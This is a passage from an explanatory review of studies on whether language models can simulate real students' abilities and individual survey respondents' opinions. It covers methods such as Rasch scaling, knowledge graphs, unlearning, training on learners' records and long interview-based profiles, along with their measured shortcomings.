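JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is larger the more evenly a distribution is spread. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In an invented example, 20% of real pupils have low scores, 60% have middling ones and 20% have high ones. If every simulated pupil has a high score, the distance is 0.61. If 80% of simulated pupils have low scores and the other 20% have middling ones, it is only 0.31.

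Something similar explains why random guessing beat all six models. The guessers' average was 31 points too low, and the models' averages were 27 to 30 points too high. But guessers differ in their luck, so their scores spread out enough to overlap with those of weak readers, while the models' scores bunched near 100%.

The comparison is a little unfair because the prompt described a single typical fifth-grader, while the real pupils were 8 to 11 years old and included struggling and excellent readers. Even a perfect imitation of the typical pupil would vary less than the real pupils did, but its average would be far below 97%.

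### Models and pupils on one scale

A raw score depends on how hard the questions are, which makes it difficult to compare a simulated fourth-grader with a simulated twelfth-grader. Item response theory, the standard method behind large school tests, deals with this by placing the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

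P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) applied this model to 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test that American pupils take in grades 4, 8 and 12. They estimated each question's difficulty as ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of real pupils who answered correctly. A question that 60% got right has a difficulty of −0.41. A test-taker with ability 0 has a 60% chance of answering it correctly, and one with ability 1 has an 80% chance.

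The average pupil has an ability of 0 on this scale. Srivatsa and colleagues converted each model's ability into a percentile by assuming that pupils' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which puts an ability of 1 at the 84th percentile. Their data gave only the share of pupils who chose each option, so they couldn't check how widely abilities vary. The exact percentiles are therefore less reliable than the order of the models.

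They tested 11 models, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to answer as an average student in a given grade. The table gives some percentiles for fourth-grade questions, where a perfect imitation of the average student would score 50.

| | Maths, plain | Maths, as a fourth-grader | Reading, plain | Reading, as a fourth-grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
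| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 99.8 | 75.3 | 99.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |

The instruction had little effect on the two strongest models in the table and too much on others. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell to the 5th percentile in reading, about where random guessing would place it. Google's LearnLM, which had extra training on teaching material, was no closer to real pupils than general-purpose models were.

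GPT-3.5 looks like a good fourth-grader, but the same approach put it at the 12th percentile in eighth-grade maths and the 46th in twelfth-grade. No combination of model and prompt worked for every grade and both subjects. On average, the grade instructions brought the models 4 to 13 points closer to the 50th percentile, depending on the test. But a researcher without real results for comparison can't tell whether a particular model improved.

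The most elaborate prompt instructed the model to first judge whether an average pupil would get the question right and, if not, to choose the wrong answer that pupil would most likely pick. This prompt changed scores more than simpler ones did, though not always for the better. It also assumes that the model can predict which questions pupils find hard.

### Which questions people find hard

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 21 models and more than 4,000 questions of known difficulty. The questions came from the American medical licensing examination, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. The difficulty figures were therefore based mostly on medical students, English learners and college applicants, not young children.

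Each model was given the question with the right answer and estimated the question's difficulty. The rank correlation between estimated and real difficulty, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, averaged only 0.28. It ranged from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on SAT maths. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models also tended to underestimate how hard the questions were, and their estimates were closer to one another than to the human figures.

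Li and colleagues then had the 21 models take the tests themselves and fitted a Rasch model to the results, as if the models were a class of students. The questions that were hard for the models often differed from those that were hard for people. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for humans, 70% were each answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. The correlation between difficulty for the models and difficulty for people ranged from 0.13 to 0.39 and averaged 0.28 over the four tests. Li and colleagues describe this as even worse than the models' own estimates of difficulty, but the average correlation for those estimates was also 0.28. It is worse only than the estimates of the better models.

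Telling the models to answer as a weak student typically changed their scores by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT maths fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 72.7% to 75.0%.

Profiles were slightly more useful for estimating difficulty. No single profile helped reliably, but averaging a model's estimates across the weak, average, strong and unspecified profiles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise, since the individual profiles didn't behave like students of different abilities.

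They also found that a model's estimates of difficulty barely predicted its own mistakes, and they call this a lack of introspection. That seems too harsh, because the models had to estimate how hard a question is for people. A model that correctly rated a medical question as hard for students but easy for itself would do badly on this measure.

### Why a right answer is hard to suppress

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *competence paradox* for the problem of asking a model trained to be as capable as possible to behave like someone who only partly understands. A child can't use a method they have never learned, but a model that has learned it can't "unknow" it, and that knowledge continues to shape its output whatever the profile describes. The profile adds a few words to the prompt, but the question and the text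 containing the answer remain there and make the right answer likely.

Knowing too much can't be the whole obstacle, because human tutors sometimes pretend not to know something so that a pupil has to explain it, as Yuan and colleagues mention. But an experienced tutor has seen hundreds of pupils go wrong and can copy their mistakes. A model told to "act as a fifth-grader" has to work out what those mistakes are, and the evidence on difficulty suggests that it does this poorly.

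They propose replacing the vague profile with a stated limit on what the simulated learner knows. Researchers would specify which concepts, strategies and resources the learner can use at a given moment, what it misunderstands, and how all this changes with teaching. An algebra question analysed in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what such a specification would require. A car travels 25 miles on a gallon of petrol, which costs $4, and the driver wants to spend $5 less each week. The number of miles to cut, m, follows from (4/25)m = 5. Someone who inverts the rate will choose (25/4)m = 5.

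A faithful simulation of that student has to turn the rate upside down whenever a question involves this kind of conversion, and give an explanation that follows from the same misunderstanding. It should keep doing both when the numbers or wording change. On questions that don't involve rates, it should do as well as the student would, without using methods the student hasn't learned or making random mistakes.

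Yuan and colleagues also suggest that every study label how fully it specifies the learner, on a scale from E0, where nothing is specified, to E4, where the learner's knowledge and how it changes both come from records of real learners. A prompt that mentions only a school grade would be at E0. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that specifying a limit is enough to keep a model within it.

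### The right number of mistakes on the wrong questions

Lowering a model's score is easy if it doesn't matter which questions it gets wrong. Balog and Bakken took two models' nearly perfect answers and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. They also told the models to answer only about two in three questions correctly, and they developed their own correction method based on children's limited working memory.

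In this repair, the model reads the text and lists a few facts from it. The program then deletes the text, and the model answers from the list. In one version, the model lists the four most important facts and uses them for every question. In the other, it rereads the text for each question and lists two facts that seem relevant. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Its last column is the correlation between how often simulated and real pupils got each question right.

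| | Error in the average score | Distance between score distributions | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profile | 27.9 points | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Instruction to get two in three right | 27.7 points | 0.661 | 0.220 |
| Mistakes added at random | 0.1 points | 0.102 | 0.216 |
| Four main facts | 3.7 points | 0.093 | 0.301 |
| Four facts drawn at random from twelve | 0.4 points | 0.084 | 0.304 |
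| Two facts for each question | 23.8 points | 0.475 | 0.455 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| The other half of the real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.006 | 0.895 |

Random mistakes produced a distribution of scores almost as realistic as the one from the four-fact memory. Both methods would be bad at finding the difficult questions in a new test, though a teacher who looked only at the first two columns might trust either of them to do it.

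The guessers' correlation of 0.409 is surprisingly high for a method that never looks at the text, presumably because of the format of the questions. Guessers seldom succeed on questions that require ticking exactly the right set of boxes, and the pupils also found those questions the hardest. A simulation therefore has to do clearly better than 0.409 to show that it captures what makes a text difficult for children. None of the six models reached 0.409 with the four-fact memory. Four did with two facts per question, but the highest correlation was only 0.455.

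The memory limit still improves the score distribution, and the two-fact version did better on questions that require inference, with correlations of 0.556 and 0.594 for the two models tested. But it made the average too high again, so neither version solves both problems. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that the model still picks sensible facts and copies them accurately, whereas a child may remember an irrelevant detail or miss the point. Facts chosen at random from a longer list worked about as well as the most important ones, which suggests that the improvement comes from withholding information rather than from imitating how children read.

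The plain instruction to get two in three answers right had no effect on Llama, but Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite followed it. Gemini's average score came within 7.3 points of the pupils', and its correlation rose from 0.290 to 0.340. A fix that works on one model may therefore not work on another.

### Deciding the mistakes outside the model

An and colleagues report that Lu and Wang (2024) gave a model a more detailed profile, listing which skills a student had mastered and which still confused the student, and asked it to predict the student's answers. The predicted answers were correct 85.2% of the time on mastered skills and 11.0% of the time on those that confused the student. The study used 20 questions and had 100 real students for comparison.

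An and colleagues had much less success with this method on 377 SAT algebra questions. Their lists marked five broad skills as mastered, shaky or not learned, but left out the worked examples that Lu and Wang had included for each skill. Asking the model to predict how a student would do worked better than asking it to answer as the student, but the predicted scores were still far too high.

| Correct answers | Near-expert | Average student | Struggling student |
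|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the student | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Skill list, answering as the student | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Skill list, predicting the student | 100% | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Student knowledge graph | 85.2% | 57.8% | 44.1% |

The last row comes from a method that takes the decision away from the language model:

1. Break an algebra textbook into 864 small facts and steps, and record which of them each question requires.
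2. Give each simulated student a probability of knowing each fact, e.g. between 10% and 30% for a struggling one.
3. For each question, draw at random whether the student knows each required fact, with a 5% chance of a careless slip on the ones they know.
4. Mark the answer as correct only if every step that counts succeeds.
5. Have the language model write an explanation that fits the result.

A student who misses any one step gets the question wrong, so the chances of knowing each step multiply. A student with a 60% chance of knowing each of three required steps has a 0.6³ ≈ 22% chance of knowing all three.

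An and colleagues also made a control with the same number of mistakes, placed at random. It had almost the same scores as the knowledge graph, but the two differed for a student who was weak on early chapters. The knowledge graph's error rate was 21.7 points higher on this student's weak skill than on other skills, compared with 6.2 points for the random mistakes and at most 1 point for any of the prompts.

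The mistakes thus fell on more suitable questions, but the choice of wrong answer was still mostly random. An and colleagues had worked out which misunderstanding leads to which wrong option, as with the upside-down rate, but their program used this information for only 19 of roughly 770 wrong answers.

The researchers also had no real students to compare with, and the lower scores follow directly from the probabilities they chose. The scores depend just as much on their rules. When they decided that forgetting a definition shouldn't make the student get the question wrong, scores rose by 14 to 19.5 points. Only data from real students could show which set of scores is more realistic.

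Similar methods can make a mistake persist over time. An and colleagues cite BEAGLE, a simulated student learning to program in Python, in which a separate program tracks what the student misunderstands. Its errors recurred at a rate of 86.2%, compared with as little as 7.8% for a model given only a prompt.

### Removing knowledge and teaching it again

If a model can't ignore what it knows, researchers can instead try to remove the knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), Song, Guo and Lin tried this with Mistral-7B and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. They used *machine unlearning*, which is further training that weakens selected knowledge while aiming to preserve the rest. For each question they wanted the model to forget, they replaced the right answer with three plausible wrong ones and trained the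 model on those.

Training on more questions made the model less accurate, even on questions about the same concepts that were not in the training set. Its accuracy on those questions fell from about 85% to 75% with the smallest training set, and to below 50% with the two largest.

Song and colleagues then taught the model again, either by training it on the right answers or through a dialogue with a second model that coached it by explaining each mistake. Both methods restored only part of the lost accuracy. In one example, the model first described a Python command, which links two error messages, as a way to hide errors from attackers. After coaching, it correctly explained that the link helps programmers find the cause of an error.

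A model trained this way is closer to a student who really doesn't know than a prompted model is, but the training may have taught it to give wrong answers without erasing what it knew. All the test questions came from the 16 concepts that Song and colleagues had targeted, so the results don't show whether the model kept its knowledge of the other six. They describe the trained model as more novice-like than prompting alone, but they compared it only with the unmodified model and left the comparison with prompts to future work. The study also included no real beginners, and nothing indicates that people forget or relearn Python in the same order as the model.

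### Training on learners' own records

The repairs described so far rely on a researcher's idea of what a weak student is like. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the records of real learners. Most learners leave too few records to train a model from scratch, so the researchers trained one model per subject on the pooled records of 100 or 200 people, then adjusted a copy for each of 60 others: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 maths students.

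The simulators were scored on two measures. *Behavioural fidelity* is how closely the simulator's responses match the person's own: the same chess move, the same choice from four answers in maths, or an essay with a similar rate and mix of errors. *Guidance responsiveness* is how often the simulator changes a wrong response to the correct one after reading a tutor's comment. The prompt for GPT-5.4 included a description of each person.

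| | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

In one chess position, three real players chose three different moves. StudentSim predicted all three correctly, and GPT-5.4 predicted none. But much of StudentSim's advantage in chess comes from training on human games in general. Maia2, an earlier program whose only information about a player is their strength, reached a fidelity of 0.454.

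The gain in maths is small and could be due to chance. The 15 students had 66 test questions each, 990 in all, so the 2.6-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points. The chess players had thousands of test positions each and far more training data, with about 1,000 records per player compared with 153 per maths student and 73 per English learner. Teachers will usually have datasets closer in size to those for maths and English.

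High responsiveness also doesn't show that a simulator is realistic, because the measure counts how often the simulator reaches the correct answer, whatever the real student would have done after the same comment. Real students often misunderstand an explanation or repeat the mistake. If real maths students corrected themselves 70% of the time, GPT-5.4's score of 0.710 would be more realistic than StudentSim's 0.918. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the tutor's comments, so we don't know how the real people would have responded to them.

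Yang and colleagues wanted a responsive simulator so they could train tutors with it. They rewarded a chess tutor when its explanation led a simulated player to a better move, then had eight chess players rate the tutor's explanations. The raters found 90.5% of the explanations free of misleading errors when StudentSim had played the student, compared with 71.6% when GPT-5.4 had played the student and 75.7% for a tutor without this training. But the tutor trained with StudentSim was also rewarded for describing the board correctly and for teaching in the intended style. The raters judged very similar qualities, so those extra rewards may explain much of the difference.

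### Teachers' judgements and long conversations

Simulated pupils can make suitable mistakes without talking like real pupils. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) summarises interviews by Martynova and colleagues (2025) with teachers who had tutored simulated students. The teachers found that the simulated students showed too little emotion and, whatever their profile, used language too complex for real learners.

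This could do harm if trainee teachers practise on such students. Yuan and colleagues warn that a simulated student who masters a difficult concept after one simple hint rewards the teacher for giving hints, when a real pupil would need much more help. They call the result a "pedagogical placebo". The warning applies especially to simulators trained to accept guidance readily.

Practice lessons also require a simulated student whose character stays consistent throughout. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested this by giving five models profiles of students with different levels of ADHD-related behaviour, such as inattention and restlessness. In 3,952 conversations of nine exchanges each, the simulated student talked about a day at school or, for comparison, at work. After every third exchange, the model answered a questionnaire about itself in character. Three other models, which hadn't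 seen the profile, rated the student's behaviour in the latest part of the conversation.

The simulated students' descriptions of themselves remained stable, but raters saw students with high or moderate levels of ADHD-related behaviour show less and less of it in free conversation. A researcher who checks a persona only by asking it about itself would therefore miss the change.

Fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework reduced the drift by up to 97%, perhaps partly because they brought the conversation back to situations in which inattention matters. A real student with ADHD might also show fewer signs of it once the conversation moves to other subjects, and the study included no real students, so it can't show how much change is normal. It also measured behaviour rather than knowledge, so it doesn't show whether a simulated pupil who starts out weak in maths is still weak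 nine exchanges later.

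## Individual people: whether a longer profile helps

A label such as "fifth-grader" or "Republican" fits millions of people who have little else in common. Simulations based on labels may fail only because the model has too little information, and a description of one person's life and opinions might work much better. Hu and Collier found that ordinary profiles explain little of people's answers, which makes this explanation plausible. The poor results of Pew's digital twins count against it, but a proper test requires giving a model both short and long profiles of the same people.

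### Two hours with an interviewer

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults and had a computer program interview each of them aloud for about two hours. The questions came from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, and ranged from the person's life story to their thoughts on race. After each answer, a language model either generated a follow-up question or moved on. The average participant was asked 82 follow-ups and spoke about 6,500 words.

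The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and gave the same answer to 79.5% of the survey questions. This retest is a benchmark for the simulations, but a simulation could in principle score higher. If people give their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88.5% of the time, their answers on two occasions will match only about 80% of the time, while a simulator that always gave each person's usual answer would be right 88.5% of the time.

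Park and colleagues first used GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. The results below are from the repeat. The demographic profile stated the person's age, gender, race, party and ideology. The survey profile contained the person's survey answers, except the one the model had to predict.

| Profile | Answers matched | Error in average answer (standard deviations) | Spread compared with real people | Correlation of attitudes with ideology |
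|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Real people (first two columns: retest) | 79.5% | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%, so the demographic profile was almost useless for predicting individuals. The longer profiles clearly helped. Some publications divide such scores by the retest figure, which makes the interview simulations about 87% as accurate as the people themselves were at repeating their own answers. On that scale, giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%.

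The longer profiles also roughly halved the error in the average answers, but the 2022 General Social Survey, a much cheaper source, was more accurate. On 132 questions from that survey, about 11% of the answers from the fullest simulation would have to change to match the participants' percentages, compared with 24% for the demographic simulation and 7% for the survey's public results. A researcher who wants percentages for a question that a good survey has already asked would therefore do better to use the survey. The interviews are useful for predicting how each person will answer.

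### Gaps in accuracy and gaps in opinion

Park and colleagues also compared how well the simulations predicted different groups. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the most and least accurately predicted groups.

| Grouped by | Demographics | Survey answers | Interview | Interview and survey answers | Retest of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
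| Education | 6.9 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Survey answers significantly narrowed the gap between ideological groups, but the interview alone did not. The interview doubled the gap between racial groups, from 1.8 to 3.6 points. Some of these differences come from how consistently people answer. People without a high school diploma and those with the lowest incomes were the hardest to predict, and they also changed their own answers most over the two weeks.

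A simulation can be equally accurate for every group and still get the size of the differences in opinion between groups wrong. The correlations with ideology are a better guide to those differences, but because the simulated answers varied less than real ones, the correlations need adjusting to show the gap between liberals and conservatives on the original scales. Multiplying each correlation by the relative spread gives 0.40 for demographics and 0.33 for the fullest profile, against 0.26 for people. On this rough calculation, the longer profile reduced the simulated gap from about 1.5 times the real one to about 1.3 times.

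The participants and their simulated counterparts also took part in five published psychology experiments, including one on how the power to decide affects trust. Park and colleagues checked whether each experiment's effect differed between the two groups in each of six pairs, such as men and women or liberals and conservatives. Among the real participants, only 2 of the 30 comparisons showed a reliable difference, about what chance would produce. The demographic simulation showed 12, none of which appeared among the real participants. The simulation with the fullest profile also showed 12, of which 11 were absent among the real participants. The fullest profile reduced the typical difference from 5.5 times the human one to 2.1 times, but false differences remained about as common.

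In the economic games, the longer profiles didn't improve predictions. The average error was 0.27 of the possible range with demographics and 0.29 with both the interview and the survey answers, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. People's accounts of their lives and values may not help much in predicting what they do when money is at stake.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data first.

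### Five hundred answers and a new question

Digital twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they copy, according to Gupta's *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (*Science News*, 2026). The broadest evidence comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, in which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people who already had twins to take part in 19 new studies. Each twin's profile contained the person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Both the person and the twin answered the new questions, which gave 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms or willingness to share an article.

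The accuracy score is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. Even random answers score fairly well.

| Profile | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

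The long profile ranked people better than the demographic one but was no more accurate. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic profile might give both a 3. A fuller profile might give them 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order, but the average error is one point either way.

The twins' average answer to a question was off by 0.35 standard deviations, about as much as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. The twins also tended to trust other people more and object less to hiring algorithms than their human counterparts did. The predictions were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, and for political moderates.

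Peng and colleagues also conclude that the twins relied on stereotypes, because their answers were closer to those from the demographic profile (a distance of 0.132) than to the real people's (0.252). This is weak evidence on its own, since human answers vary a good deal by chance and two sensible predictions will often be closer to each other than to the answer a person gives. The lack of any gain in accuracy is better evidence that the extra answers had little influence.

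Length itself made little difference. A summary of about 13,000 characters, with personality scores in place of the individual questions, worked about as well as the full 128,000-character profile.

### Why the two studies disagree

The age of the models doesn't explain why long profiles helped in one study and barely helped in the other. When Park and colleagues moved from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations based on demographics gained almost as much accuracy as those based on the fullest profiles, so the longer profile helped nearly as much with one model as with the other. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much success.

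The studies also scored answers differently. One counted exact matches, and the other gave credit for near misses. But the most likely reason for the different results is how closely the profiles were related to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a general survey from other answers to the same survey, or from an interview that covered many of the same parts of life. Peng and colleagues used personality tests and reasoning puzzles to predict reactions to new situations.

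In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) scored their twins in the same way as Peng and colleagues but took the profile and the test questions from one source, the German Socio-Economic Panel. The panel has interviewed the same households for decades and holds more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. They simulated 500 participants on 183 questions kept out of the profiles. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times that of the American twins. The 78.8% isn't better than the 72.8% that Park and colleagues achieved, because it was measured on a lenient scale and theirs counted exact matches.

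Accuracy and correlation rose with every addition to the profile, but the last quarter of the questions added little. The simulations worked better with a plain record of past questions and answers than with a written portrait of the person. Asking the models to reason first improved the ranking of people but not accuracy. None of the study's three measures (accuracy, correlation and spread) compares the averages of different groups, so the results don't show whether the simulations got those averages right.

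*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) supports the explanation based on distance. Profiles drawn from answers in the same subject area improved as the researchers added more answers. Profiles drawn from other kinds of behaviour rarely did better than a single fact about the person, partly because the researchers had to infer demographics from the data and often got them wrong.

### From no profile to a transcript

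Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes how researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer questions and had an AI system interview them. The researchers then tried to reproduce the survey's percentages in three ways: by asking a model for them directly, with no profiles, by simulating each person from demographics, and by simulating each person from demographics plus the interview transcripts.

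Simulating people from demographics gave about three times the error of the direct estimate. Using the transcripts restored half of the lost variety, but the simulations were still less accurate than an estimate that used no information about anyone. The article gives no figures on how well the simulations matched individuals.

The request changed along with the profile, so the tripling doesn't show that demographic facts are harmful. The direct estimate was a set of percentages, but each simulated person had to choose one answer, which pushes a group's results towards its most common choice. When the researchers asked for probabilities instead, the error fell by 35 to 48%. If the same reduction applies to the demographic profiles, their error would still have been roughly 1.6 to 2 times that of the direct estimate. The form of the request would then explain a large part of the failure, but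 not all.

One of the least accurate methods for reproducing percentages was among the best at identifying the most popular answer. This would be expected if simulated people choose the most popular answer more often than real people do. Prolific, like Verasight, benefits commercially from a result that favours human respondents.

### Following the profile too closely

A simulated respondent can match its profile better than the real person does. Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination* in *Answering the persona, not the person*, the study that gave two models 31 facts about each of 14,000 Europeans. A real person's answer, y, has two parts:

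y = f(x) + e,

where f(x) is the average answer of everyone with profile x, and e is whatever makes this person differ from that average. It includes experiences that the profile leaves out, and also mood and careless mistakes. A simulated answer is closer to f(x) alone, usually with some error in f.

Suppose that people with the same profile average 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but their individual answers range from 2 to 9. If the model answers 6 or 7 for nearly all of them, its answers are more typical of the profile than most real answers are, but they can't be used to predict who would answer 2 and who would answer 9.

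The measurements fit this description. People's real answers had a correlation of 0.44 with the estimated average for their profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with that average, and GPT-5-mini's had 0.55. If a model's answers were related to a real person's only through the profile average, their correlation should be the product of the two correlations with that average, which is 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The actual figures were 0.28 and 0.26, so the models' answers reflected hardly anything about individuals beyond what was typical of their profiles.

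Leaving out e flattens the models' answers, but would not by itself make profiles differ too much from one another. The models' answers also depended too strongly on the facts, which exaggerated the differences between profiles. The facts produced 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. In standard deviations, the models' answers to different profiles were spread about 1.8 and 1.6 times as widely as the real averages.

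The profile explains 19% of the variance in human answers, compared with about 70% of the variance in each model's own answers. Even if half of the human variance were noise, the profile would explain only 38% of the rest. Running the same profile repeatedly didn't restore the individual differences. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the profile doesn't explain.

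The models relied on a few facts at a time, usually those closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the three most influential facts, about half of the variation due to the profile disappeared. When they withheld only the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Adding a fact to such a profile may therefore have no effect, or the model may rely too heavily on the new fact.

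*Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation* (Qin, Li and Cheng, 2026) found much the same pattern in simulations of American opinion on climate change. The study tried six sets of facts about people with two older open models, Llama 3.1-70B and Mixtral 8x22B. It measured the overall distribution of answers, the differences between groups, and the links between the facts and people's opinions, but not the accuracy for individuals. Short profiles often did as well as long ones or better. Moderately detailed profiles sometimes improved on basic ones, but further detail didn't reliably help and could make the group differences and links less accurate.

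The best choice of facts also depended on the aim. Facts taken from an existing survey questionnaire gave the most realistic distribution, while facts selected by statistical analysis gave the most realistic differences between groups. A researcher comparing groups may therefore need different profiles of the same people than one estimating a national percentage.

### Which added information helps

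Adding more demographic facts to a profile helps little. The 14 facts used in the American twin study raised accuracy by only about one point over an empty profile. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that attitudes such as party and ideology improved predictions of the 2024 vote most consistently.

Attitudes and interviews help with different questions, as the results of Park and colleagues show when separated by subject.

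| Answers matched | Demographics | Survey answers | Interview | Interview and survey answers | Retest of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and vote | 62% | 69% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 68% | 65% | 69% | 79% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and class | 45% | 62% | 66% | 68% | 76% |
| Facts and behaviour | 65% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 85% |

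A person's other stated opinions were the best single source for predicting their opinions, but this depends on having their answers to similar questions. In an earlier test on 100 of the participants, GPT-4o matched 64% of answers when the survey profile left out only the question to be predicted, and 60% when it left out the whole block of related questions. Given demographics instead, GPT-4o matched about 56% across the full sample, so roughly half of the benefit came from closely related answers.

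The interview's advantage was greatest on facts, which people tend to mention when they tell their life story. The interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and the answers to another four in ten could be inferred from it. The person's exact words mattered much less than this content. A bullet-point summary kept 91% of the interview's advantage over demographics, and a random fifth of the transcript kept 74%. The short self-description, also in the person's own words, was no better than demographics.

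Text that a model makes up to extend a profile contains no information about the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which bias grew as the profiles included more made-up text.

The kinds of information that help are also the expensive ones to collect. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. A researcher with only one question could ask the participants directly, so the expense makes sense only if the profiles will be used for many later questions on subjects that the interview or survey covered.

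## Why simulated groups come out wrong, and which methods change that

Even with the fullest profiles, simulated answers varied less than real ones and followed ideology too closely, so part of the error probably comes from how a model turns a profile into an answer.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested that step without simulating people. They told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and ran the prompt 200 times. It answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. But when a single prompt asked for the distribution itself, GPT-4o gave the right percentages.

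A model needs no knowledge of people to repeat a split that is already in its prompt, so the same comparison on survey questions matters more. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions under 100 profiles with six facts each. They also asked it, without any profile, what percentage of the population would choose each option. They measured error by total variation distance, which is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the real and simulated results to match.

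GPT-4o's direct estimates of national opinion were much more accurate than the answers of its simulated respondents, with an error of 0.22 compared with 0.46, though they were still well off. Replacing the standard profiles with those of the people who had actually answered each question did not reduce the simulated respondents' error (0.48). In a smaller test, 57% of the combinations of profile and question produced the same answer in all 50 runs. The comparison covers only national figures, so it doesn't show how well the model can describe each group.

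### From a majority to unanimity

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and a model assigns exactly these probabilities. If every simulated respondent gives the likelier answer for their group, support becomes 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. The disagreement within each group disappears, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100.

If the real figures are instead 75% and 55%, both groups have a majority in favour, so every simulated respondent says yes and the gap disappears. The same fault can exaggerate one difference and erase another, depending on whether the two majorities are on the same side.

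Most models are less extreme than this. A milder version of the fault multiplies the log-odds of an answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by some factor k, which turns a probability p into

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The table shows what happens to a real gap of 20 points.

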